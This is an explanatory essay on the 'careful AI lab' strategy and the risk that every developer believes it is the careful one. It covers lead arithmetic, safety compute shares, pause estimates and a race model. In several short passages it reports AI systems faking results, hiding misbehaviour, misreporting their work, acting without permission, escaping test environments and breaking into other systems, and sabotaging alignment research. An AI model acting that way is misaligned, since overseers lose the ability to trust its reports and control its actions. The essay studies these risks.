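# The "successful, careful AI project" strategy and the risk that every lab thinks it is the careful one

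## What is a "successful, careful AI project"?

A "successful, careful AI project" is a company or other organisation that builds advanced artificial intelligence, is at or near the front of its field, and takes the risk of catastrophe more seriously than its rivals do. The phrase comes from *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a January 2023 piece by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He argued that one such organisation could enormously improve the world's chances of surviving the arrival of very powerful AI. People who worry about AI risk disagree sharply about the idea because it gives them a reason to build the technology they are worried about.

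In a short passage near the end of the essay, Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a company so far ahead that its competitors would need months to catch up. Such a company could pour its money, its top people and its AI systems into safety research. By then, those systems might do work comparable to that of leading human scientists. The company would hope to find safety measures that it could publish for everyone to use. Publication matters because a technique kept inside the company would make only that company's systems safe, and Karnofsky was worried about other companies' systems too.

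A careful AI developer takes catastrophic risk more seriously than its rivals and makes sacrifices to reduce it. A developer's lead is the time, usually measured in months, that its nearest rival would need to match its most capable system. A developer spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work, even though this lets rivals catch up. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Capabilities work is research and training that make AI systems more powerful. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and on checking that they do.

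Karnofsky was mainly concerned about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. He traced this danger to training, which is largely trial and error. A system attempts a task, judges score the result, and training strengthens whatever scored well. But judges make mistakes. If a system fakes data to make a new algorithm look better than the old one, and the judges believe it, training rewards the faking. A developer that catches the problem can train against it, but the system may then either fake less often or hide it better, and ordinary testing may not show which. Karnofsky considered this argument far from conclusive. He allowed that misalignment might turn out to be barely a problem, in which case there would still be the dangers of theft by an authoritarian state and reckless sale of powerful systems.

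### Racing through a minefield

In December 2022, a month before the essay, Karnofsky described the problem that a careful developer is supposed to help with. A company has good reason to think it is about to build extraordinarily powerful AI. It may cause a global disaster if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less cautious may get there first. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which every runner wants to be ahead, haste sets off mines, and one mine is big enough to endanger all the runners.

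He sorted the runners into cautious and incautious. He hoped that the cautious together would always be strong enough to contain the incautious, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by keeping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containment might well require powerful AI, for instance to find and patch security holes before a hostile system exploits them. So if the cautious all stayed out of AI development, the incautious would probably end up with the stronger systems. The case for a careful developer depends on this argument. Someone who rejects it, perhaps because they think governments could contain the incautious without AI of their own, has much less reason to want a careful company at the frontier.

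In the minefield argument, Karnofsky also noted that two companies might both love to go slowly but still race because each fears the other will be less careful. He thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because some of the many organisations trying to build such systems might still not bother with the extra work. In a footnote, he conceded that a developer comparing its own systems with other people's could easily be biased towards thinking that its own were safer and it should go ahead.

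The January essay illustrates a developer that fails this test with an argument between two people at a leading AI company. The first wants to hold off on a bigger model until there is evidence that the risk is low. The second replies that some less cautious company would go ahead instead. The second speaker also rejects lobbying for regulation, because other countries would catch up, and serious protection against foreign spies, because it would take too much time. Nor, in this speaker's view, can the company spare a larger share of its budget and staff for speculative safety research. The reason for each refusal is the need to stay ahead. Presumably the first speaker would win at least some of these arguments at a careful developer. But the second speaker also believes that the competition is less cautious, and so already thinks of the company as the careful one.

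### One play among four

Karnofsky returned to the idea in June 2023, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which lists four measures. He called it a "playbook" rather than a "plan" because he thought humanity had some chance of avoiding disaster even if it did little more than it was already doing, so each measure could improve the odds without the others succeeding.

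1. Alignment research. Modest progress might be enough if the first systems of roughly human ability turn out to be fairly easy to align. The big prize would be a technique that is cheap and keeps working on systems far more capable than people.
2. Standards and monitoring. A few leading companies would commit themselves to holding back any system that failed agreed tests, others would feel pressure to join, and governments might later turn the practice into law.
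3. A successful, careful AI lab.
4. Information security, meaning above all protection of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need in order to run a copy.

The parts depend on each other more than the word "playbook" suggests. A careful developer with poor security could quickly lose its lead through theft by the kind of organisation it was trying to stay ahead of. Binding standards for all developers would somewhat reduce the reliance on any one company's restraint.

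Karnofsky described a smaller and a larger success for the lab itself. The smaller is a company that is moderately competitive and substantially more concerned about alignment than its peers. It could earn money to support safety work, set practices for others to copy, and give people who care about alignment experience and credibility. The larger, which he described in January, is a lead of several months, which could allow AI systems to do huge amounts of alignment research. He thought it plausible that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in only months, and that this could still be long enough for a great deal of automated work.

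Karnofsky called this part of the playbook "highly controversial" and noted that his audience often assumed it would do net harm. He was uneasy about it himself and rated helping AI labs the trickiest of his four interventions and the one with the largest downside. He wrote that a lab can do more or less unlimited damage and that outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, those leaders will nearly always have an argument for moving as fast as possible now so they can stay relevant and do good later.

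He still thought the strategy could be worth it. He argued that a lab need not speed up the field much if it releases nothing more advanced than what others have already released. (A developer with a real lead would then have to withhold its best systems and still fund the work needed to stay ahead.) He also thought the prevailing opinion about which labs were relatively good actors was some evidence that they were. And he rejected the charge that joining the race makes one part of the problem, because he thought most people pushing AI forward hardly believed in or cared about existential risk and so would not slow down just because worried people stayed out. That last argument depends on his description of the rivals being accurate. If a rival's leaders also fear catastrophe, and race because they distrust the other careful developer, staying out might change what they do.

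When Karnofsky first proposed the idea, he pointed out that "careful" and "successful" are "arguably contradictory". A company becomes successful by protecting its technological position and its profits, and most of what he wanted a careful company to do looks quite different from that.

### The objection

Akash Wasil raised the objection in the comments under the January essay within two days of its publication. Lawfare now lists Wasil as a senior research associate at the Center for International Governance Innovation, working on AI and national security. Wasil liked the essay but asked whether the imagined company, after putting capabilities work first for a while to stay ahead, would know when to stop and move its resources into safety.

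Wasil's biggest fear about promoting the idea was that every company trying to build general AI would think it could be the successful, careful one and use this to further justify capabilities work, and that it seems hard to know when such a company is supposed to pause. Wasil asked whether Karnofsky expected companies to run tests to determine when to pause, or just to recognize the moment when it came.

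Every lab can sincerely believe it is the careful one, because "careful" here means more careful than rivals, and each company makes that comparison for itself. If five developers all accept Karnofsky's argument and each concludes that the other four are less careful, all five will race for the sake of safety. At most one of them can be right, and the strategy as Karnofsky stated it has no step at which the others would find out they are wrong.

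Part (b) grew out of Wasil's earlier essay *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*. OpenAI had proposed to build AI assistants that would be better than people at alignment research, then use them to align their successors. Wasil broke this into six steps and judged that OpenAI had dealt adequately with only one, building the assistant. Wasil found the plan inadequate on using the assistant mainly for alignment and slowing capabilities work when necessary, and found nothing in it about how OpenAI would decide that it was safe to build a more powerful assistant.

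Wasil worried about how the decision to build a more capable model would feel to the person making it. A well-meaning researcher might have a model that doubles the speed of alignment research. A slightly larger model might speed it up tenfold, every model so far has been safe, and the current one identifies no major problems. So the researcher builds the larger model, and can repeat the reasoning at the next size up. Because a more capable system is also a better safety researcher, the case for safety work is never clearly separate from the case for capabilities work. A useful assistant would not by itself shift the balance between the two either. Wasil estimated that OpenAI then had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 mainly on alignment, and asked whether a tool that tripled everyone's productivity would just preserve that ratio.

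The two parts also make each other worse. A company convinced that it is the careful one has a special reason not to pause, because pausing would give the lead to a competitor it trusts less.

Karnofsky agreed in a brief reply that this was a concern. He wrote that, in theory, people who think about the risks constantly should be able to make a reasonable decision about when to pause. In practice, he saw a lot of important work to do beforehand to make a pause more likely, including work on safety standards. By October 2023, as he recounted in *We're not ready*, he had spent much of several months helping to get companies to adopt scaling policies, which are published rules that tie further training or release of models to safeguards.

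That is a fair answer to the question about pausing, or at least a plan for finding one, but it doesn't address the worry that every company will cast itself as the careful one. Karnofsky comes closer in the playbook, where he warns about leaders who always have a reason to move fast. But his advice there is for people deciding which lab to help, who need to judge its leadership well. He offers no method that would stop a lab from misjudging itself.

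### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky disclosed in the playbook that his wife is a co-founder and the President of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that she owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that this might affect his views, and added in a note that they would still be married if he disagreed sharply with Anthropic's strategy. He made much the same disclosure in *We're not ready*. He later joined Anthropic, and in July 2025 Rob Wiblin asked him about the case for and against working there in a long interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. They also discussed whether anyone can trust Anthropic or any other AI company.

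In his defence, Karnofsky has said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him, and that nearly everything he advocates would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. This is persuasive for a pause or strict standards, but less so for the careful lab, since the first benefit the playbook lists for such a lab is making lots of money. The conflict of interest doesn't refute the argument, which should be judged on its premises. It matters most in deciding which companies deserve trust, and Karnofsky himself says there is no failsafe method for doing that.

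### What has to be true

For the strategy to work in its strong form, four things have to be true of the same developer at the same time.

1. The lead is real. Rivals would need months to catch up, and they cannot skip those months by stealing the model. The developer also has to know roughly how far ahead it is, which is hard when competitors keep their best systems private. A merely competitive lab can do some good without a lead, but it cannot buy much time.

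2. The developer spends the lead on safety. Being ahead achieves nothing by itself, and spending a lead uses it up. The company therefore has to choose a moment, accept that rivals will gain on it, and hold to the choice while investors and staff watch the gap close.

3. The developer is in fact careful. Its own conviction is poor evidence, because on Wasil's account the careless developers will share it. Something has to set the careful company apart that a careless one could not just as easily say about itself.

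4. Its presence does not worsen the race. One more strong competitor may frighten the others into moving faster, or may lead them to copy its safety practices, the hope that Anthropic calls a "race to the top". There is a political cost to count as well. Another reader, arguing with Karnofsky about the strategy, pointed out that a lab has to attract investors and talent, and can hardly do so while saying loudly that everyone should slow down until AI is provably safe. On that view even a sincere careful developer ends up as a force against the slowdown that its own fears would recommend.

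## How would a developer turn a lead into safety?

A developer turns a lead into safety by using its sales to fund safety research and having its researchers study the company's own models. Later, those models do much of the research, and the company shares the results. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, the smaller success is a careful company that is merely competitive. That company needs only the money, the models and some willingness to share. The larger success also requires a lead, so that automated research has time to work.

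### From revenue to results

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Customers pay that much only for models about as good as the competition's. Even a moderately competitive company therefore has to keep spending on capabilities work to fund its safety work.

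Access to the newest models matters because some faults appear only in them. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Only people with access to the unreleased model could have found these faults. This advantage is temporary, because outsiders can usually download a model nearly as capable within months.

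In four months, a team of human researchers might finish a paper or two. Karnofsky's larger case depends on AI systems doing the research. He had most hope for lines of research that people had already developed substantially, especially interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He thought a company could make productive use of a huge number of automated researchers in that field.

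AI systems already do a lot of research at the leading companies. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of research and development at Anthropic, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year, and that more than 30,000 agents are at work there at any one time. These numbers measure effort and cover research of every kind. They make it plausible that a company could assign a very large automated workforce to alignment, but they don't measure how much alignment research that workforce would produce.

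The last step is to get the results into other companies' systems. This is easiest when a technique takes few resources to run, as Karnofsky hoped, but current safety measures can take a lot. OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% of computing power, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Even if a careful developer published every detail of such a system, a less worried competitor might still prefer to use that computing power for something else.

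If the research fails, the company can instead use its lead to demonstrate that AI is dangerous, which Karnofsky calls threat assessment. He imagines researchers seeing a model misbehave, training the misbehaviour away, and then using interpretability to find that the model still checks each situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. He thinks even one such hard-won observation could be very valuable because it would strengthen the case for binding standards.

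### Magma

Josh Clymer developed the idea in more detail in *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He asks what Magma, a hypothetical responsible frontier developer, should do given that it controls only its own actions and has competitors close behind.

Three outcomes are acceptable for Magma. It can build AI systems that it has good reason to trust with safety research, so that its human researchers become obsolete and hand the problem over. It can help bring about a long pause that the other developers also observe. Or it can give up its position at the frontier, which Clymer calls self-destruction. The handover is the most interesting of these because Magma's staff would need to align a system good enough to take over from them, and check that they have succeeded, rather than work out how to align a superintelligence.

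Clymer would have Magma scale up aggressively until its AI systems meaningfully speed up AI research and development, and seriously consider slowing down only then. Until that point, Magma would put most of its safety resources into preparation: warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI systems for safety research, and building security strong enough to stop the theft of its models. Clymer reasons that time just after AI starts to accelerate research is worth far more than time before it, so a company should save its lead for then.

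This gives a rough answer to Wasil's question about when to stop. It also means that for years Magma's training schedule would look much like that of a company that never intended to slow down. The threshold is a matter of judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. If a doubling counts as meaningful, Anthropic has reached the point at which Magma would stop preserving its lead and start to consider using it.

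### What would four months buy?

The arithmetic of spending a lead is easiest to follow in an invented case. All the numbers here are illustrative.

A developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Each month it uses 90 units of computing power for capabilities research and 10 for safety research. It now moves half of the capabilities share, 45 units, to safety. If progress is proportional to computing power, the developer advances at half its old pace. A rival that keeps going at the developer's old pace would gain half a month of progress every month and draw level after eight months. By then the developer would have put an extra 360 units into safety, as much as it would have used in three years at the old rate.

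More generally, if the developer moves a share *x* of its capabilities budget and the rival progresses at *r* times the developer's old pace, a four-month lead equals 4*r* months of the developer's old progress. The rival closes *r* − (1 − *x*) of those months each calendar month, so the lead lasts 4*r* / (*r* − 1 + *x*) months. If the developer moves half the budget, the results are as follows.

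| Rival's pace (developer's old pace = 1) | Months until the rival draws level | Extra safety research, in months of the old safety budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | 54 |
| 1 | 8 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 27 |

A four-month lead means that if the developer stopped capabilities work altogether, the rival would catch up in four months, whatever its pace. The developer would gain 36 months' worth of safety research by stopping. It therefore gets more from using its lead all at once if the rival is faster, and from spreading it out if the rival is slower. If the two are equally fast, the timing makes no difference, and a four-month lead is worth four months of the capabilities budget.

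If AI doubles the pace of research at both companies, a gap that once took four months to close takes two. The developer gets twice as much research from each unit of computing power but has half as long to use it, so it still ends up with 36 months' worth of safety research. Faster research helps the strategy only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the rival's, or if the lead somehow stays at four calendar months while everything else speeds up.

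A speed-up helps the leader much more if its rivals don't share it. If the developer's research doubles in pace and its rivals' does not, it can progress as fast as before on half the budget. The lead then stays at four months, and safety research runs at 11 times its former rate. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the lead would last a little over 11 months. At the high end, the lead would grow even if the developer used more than half of its computing power for safety. But OpenAI's researchers have agents too, so any advantage Anthropic has in automated research is presumably much smaller than the speed-up METR measured.

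AI may also be better at capabilities work than at alignment research. Suppose it doubles the pace of capabilities progress at both companies but makes safety research only 1.2 times as productive. The lead then yields less than 22 months' worth of safety research, down from 36.

Assuming that progress is proportional to computing power could understate or overstate the benefit of a lead. Halving the computing power behind capabilities might slow them by less than half, because ideas and staff also matter, in which case the lead would last longer. But a safety team that suddenly has five and a half times as much computing power may not have enough good experiments to run on it.

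### How long are the leads in late 2026?

Four months is probably close to the largest lead any American company could claim over its nearest American rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Short leads help his argument that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice, but his estimate roughly matches what others have measured.

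Those measurements mostly concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Which lead matters depends on what a developer wants the time for. A company worried about AI-assisted hacking may have half a year before comparable tools are free to everyone, but its lead in general ability may be only about three months.

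These comparisons all use released models, so a company with a stronger unreleased model is further ahead than they show, unless its rivals have one too.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. In September, Mowshowitz urged the company to hold back again and release no new top model until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He thought Anthropic had a clear edge at the high end after OpenAI's cancellation.

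Holding back a release uses up only part of a developer's lead. Rivals catch up in the market and the company forgoes revenue, but it can keep using the withheld model to build the next one. To use the lead in the way Karnofsky and Clymer have in mind, the developer has to move researchers, machines and computing power from capabilities work to safety work.

### How much goes to safety?

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Ghaffary gives a range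 of 6 to 12%, depending on the type of research. But in EconoTimes' account, 12% is the share for research driven by AI, which is a different quantity, so 6% is the safer number to use.

A 6% share for safety could be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that had gone to research, the safety share would have been about $600 million for the quarter. The true figure must be lower, because much of the computing power serves customers.

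OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, later told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI's figure is the size of a change, while Anthropic's 6% is a total, and the two companies may well define "safety" differently. So we can't tell from these figures which company does more.

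They do show how far both are from using up a lead as the strategy describes. In the invented case, a developer that moved 10% of its capabilities budget to safety would take 40 months to use up a four-month lead over an equally fast rival. At 5%, it would take 80 months. A company that really was four months ahead could do far more safety research than these shifts would fund before competition forced it to choose.

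In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Later that month, Fortune reported that the company had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Superalignment was one of several safety-focused teams that OpenAI disbanded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The 20% overhead for monitoring in 2026 is unrelated to the pledge, and goes to watching AI systems at work rather than researching how to align them.

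Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised amount would quickly have become a small share of its spending on computing. That spending has been growing about threefold a year, by You's estimate. At that rate it multiplies by 27 in three years, so 20% of the 2023 level would be less than 1% of the 2026 level. A pledge fixed to today's resources commits a company to very little at the time Karnofsky and Clymer think the money would matter most.

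The clearest current example of a developer turning capabilities effort into safety effort is Anthropic's reassignment of staff during its training delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches.

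### Why six weeks came to two or three days

The delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a new model learns from a mass of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

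The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues while the big training run waits. People and AI agents keep testing ideas in smaller experiments, and the run can use what they have found when it starts, which makes up for some of the lost time. The company also loses six weeks of the new model's help with research, but its current best model is nearly as useful.

Under a waiting period, a company that has finished training a model may not use it for capabilities research until a set time has passed. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait with each new frontier model, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model on the same proposals, with superintelligence as the end point. Because their results are further output from that model, they can't count as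 independent support for it.

| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, research continuing | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
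| Longer wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

Waiting before using each new model helps more than delaying a single training run, because the waits recur and their effects add up. Gould and Bostock still found the gains small because, much as with the training delay, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

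Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the training delay, and describes the results for the longer waits as medians of wide distributions. So the exact number of days deserves little weight, but a moderate error wouldn't close the gap between six weeks and a few days.

Amodei's description of the delay as substantial can also be true, since he was comparing it with the gap between competitors. Six weeks is a good part of a lead of a few months if Anthropic's next product really arrives six weeks later. But if research continues during the delay and the company recovers most of the lost time, it gives up less than six weeks of its lead, and the world gains less than six weeks. The benefit of the delay then depends mainly on the engineers who changed jobs, and on whether they stay in safety work once training starts.

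### Can alignment research be bought?

The discussion so far depends on the assumption that a company can get more safety research by paying for more people, machines and computing power. This is the weakest assumption in the strategy. If it is wrong, a developer could give up its whole lead and gain little safety.

Some alignment work does fit the assumption. Interpretability involves many experiments that can run in parallel. So does searching for situations in which a model misbehaves, and anyone can confirm such a case by rerunning it. A company with tens of thousands of agents could plausibly do years of such work in a few months.

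Other parts of the safety problem are harder to hand over to AI. A company can measure whether an AI system's idea makes training faster. But if the system proposes a way to make a much more capable successor honest, the company may not be able to run the most important test until that successor exists, and a successor that has learned to hide its faults could pass. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and judging whether a safety argument is sound is hardly one of those. METR also found that most of the gain at Anthropic came from AI assisting researchers, and little from AI working alone. If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, the time this takes them will limit progress, and more agents will mostly add to the work waiting for review.

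The company may also be unable to trust the AI systems it assigns to alignment research. A misaligned system has a reason to do the research badly, or to produce work that looks better than it is. Clymer's handover requires Magma to have solved this for at least one generation of systems before it relies on them. A system too weak to deceive its supervisors would be safer to use, but might not be capable enough to solve alignment.

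The automated workforce that can do alignment research can also build the next model, and the commercial pressure to use it for that is strong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A careful developer therefore has its strongest incentive to build the next model in the same months that automated research lets it do alignment work quickly.

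How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he could find no explanation of why Amodei believes this. He had put the disagreement more generously a month earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). There he wrote that Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within range of its methods, but that things look grim for everyone if solving them takes much more than operational excellence and caring about safety.

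Lifland is on the pessimistic side. He and his colleagues think that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Amodei's estimate is much lower. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough without slower progress in capabilities. As Gould and Bostock quote him, "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A year or two is still longer than any lead an American company now has over its domestic rivals. In the invented case, a four-month lead allowed eight months of work at half speed. To get a year or two at that speed, a developer would have to start 6 to 12 months ahead or persuade its rivals to slow down as well.

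Demonstrating danger takes less of a lead than finding a general solution to safety. It also doesn't require much trust in automated researchers, because people can check a single clear case of a model deceiving its developers. A few months might well be enough to find one. But competitors would have to believe evidence from a company that gains if they slow down.

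## Why might every developer conclude that it is the careful one?

A developer can come to see itself as the careful one without anybody lying. The argument for joining the race requires only that a developer be less dangerous than its rivals. A developer's leaders may honestly misjudge how it compares, and the people who would have corrected them may have resigned. These causes need different remedies. Better measurement could correct an honest mistake, but it would do little for a company whose investors and staff all benefit from the mistake.

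### Being less dangerous than the others

Suppose three developers have equal chances of being the first to build very powerful AI. Each thinks the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it wins and 30% if either of the others does. If a developer stays out, a rival wins, so it estimates the risk at 30%. If it joins, it has a one-in-three chance of winning and its estimate is 25% (a third of 15 plus two thirds of 30), so joining seems to lower the risk by five percentage points.

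Another competitor may also make every developer hurry. Suppose each entry adds *r* points to the risk, whoever wins. Joining still looks worthwhile to a developer if *r* is less than the gap in risk it sees between itself and its rivals, multiplied by its chance of winning. In this example, that limit is 5 points with three developers equally likely to win, and 3 points with five.

All three developers can reason this way, but they can't all be right. What joining really does depends on the true risks.

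| True risks | Effect on overall risk when the developer joins two others |
|---|---|
| The developer 15%, both rivals 30% | *r* − 5 points |
| All three 30% | + *r* points |
| The developer 30%, one rival 15%, the other rival 30% | *r* + 2.5 points |

In the last row, the risk would average 22.5% if the developer stayed out, because the rival with a 15% risk would then have an even chance of winning. If the developer joins, making three in the race, the average rises to 25%. So a developer that wrongly thinks it is careful does the most harm when one of its rivals really is careful, because it reduces that rival's chance of winning.

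Now suppose the risk would be 30% without any pressure to hurry, *r* is 2, and all three are equally dangerous. Once all three have joined, the risk is 36%, but each still believes that its own entry cut the risk by three points.

The 15% and 30% figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured anything like them. They come from an online argument about Anthropic, in which one participant asked what an employee should do if they believed in such a gap. The participant doubted that most of the staff thought this way, but believed that some of the most influential did. A critic replied that the comparison must also include the chance that Anthropic comes first and the chance that the other developers then don't build their own systems. The first participant agreed that the benefit isn't simply the difference between the two numbers, but thought the first company to build the technology might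 still shape how people use and regulate it.

The worked example accounts for the chance of coming first, but not for the possibility that the losing developers might keep building. If they do, the 15% has to include the risk from whatever they build later, and the gap shrinks.

Another critic in the same argument could see no principle that would let Anthropic build a technology that might kill everyone but forbid others to do so. The comparison doesn't provide one, because any developer that makes it can use it to justify building. It also doesn't account for how large the risk is. A developer that put its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 80%, and its rivals' at 95%, would reach the same conclusion as the one at 15%.

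Some people think the true gap in safety between developers is close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They add that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless." If they are right, a new developer adds haste to the race without any safety benefit to offset it. Amodei clearly disagrees, since he thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. The comparative argument works only if some developer in the race is much safer than the rest, and that depends on how hard alignment is as well as on how hard the developer tries.

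### The Saviour's Trap

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) includes two things the example leaves out: the prize for winning and the harm from a catastrophe. It models a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, first posted the paper in December 2025.

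Whoever deploys first loses *C*. If the system is aligned, that player gains *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is misaligned, a catastrophe follows and each player loses *D*. The probability that the system is aligned is π.

- Going first is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *C*.
- Coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*.

A catastrophe harms the player just as much in second place as in first, so its size doesn't affect which position the player prefers. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *C*. A player will therefore deploy in some cases where it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more by letting the other go first. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region".

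The cancellation fails if a player believes that its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Write π₁ for its estimate of its own chance and π₂ for its estimate of the rival's. Going first is now better by

π₁*V* − *C* + *D*(π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", meaning the harm the player thinks it prevents by getting there before somebody worse. This premium lowers the smallest prize that makes going first worthwhile from *C*/π₁ to (*C* − *D*(π₁ − π₂))/π₁.

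With the 15% and 30% from the earlier example, π₁ = 0.85 and π₂ = 0.70. If the cost of deployment is 1, the formulas give these results.

| Cost of catastrophe | Prize at which deploying breaks even | Prize at which going first beats coming second, if the rival seems equally safe | The same, if the rival seems twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 1.18 | 0.29 |
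| 10 | 2.94 | 1.18 | −0.59 |

As the possible catastrophe gets worse, the would-be saviour will deploy first for a smaller prize, whereas a cautious investor would want a larger one. If the catastrophe's harm is set at 10, the would-be saviour would deploy first even with nothing to win. Tan concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe, and most distrustful of their rivals' safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race.

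Under the equations, the saviour premium is a real benefit if the player really is safer. It becomes a trap when the player is wrong about being safer, or when both players believe they are safer and each rushes to forestall the other. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, but each extra month helps less than the one before. A developer that would have reached a 15% risk of misalignment ends up at 28% if it cuts its research time by a third. If it hurries to beat a rival at 30%, it can therefore lose nearly all of the safety advantage that was its reason for hurrying.

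One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, so that the loser has less to fear. This works when players think they are equally safe, because an even split leaves neither with a reason to rush. But a developer that sees the 15-point gap and sets the harm from a catastrophe at 10 would still rather go first, whatever the size of the prize. Money may not slow down a company that believes it is saving the world from its competitors.

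The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys. Waiting therefore never prevents a catastrophe, and the model leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts the model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and can reach stable cooperation if the expected harm is large enough. Much of what a company needs to know when deciding today whether to support a joint pause is whether its rivals would also wait, and Tan's model assumes they would not.

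### Honest mistakes

Tan mostly assumes that developers believe they are safer than their rivals, though a planned extension would derive this belief from differences in safety spending. The belief may partly be a mistake.

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell no one, but when war broke out he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. By the time he left the Manhattan Project, he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, errors that both favoured his own side.

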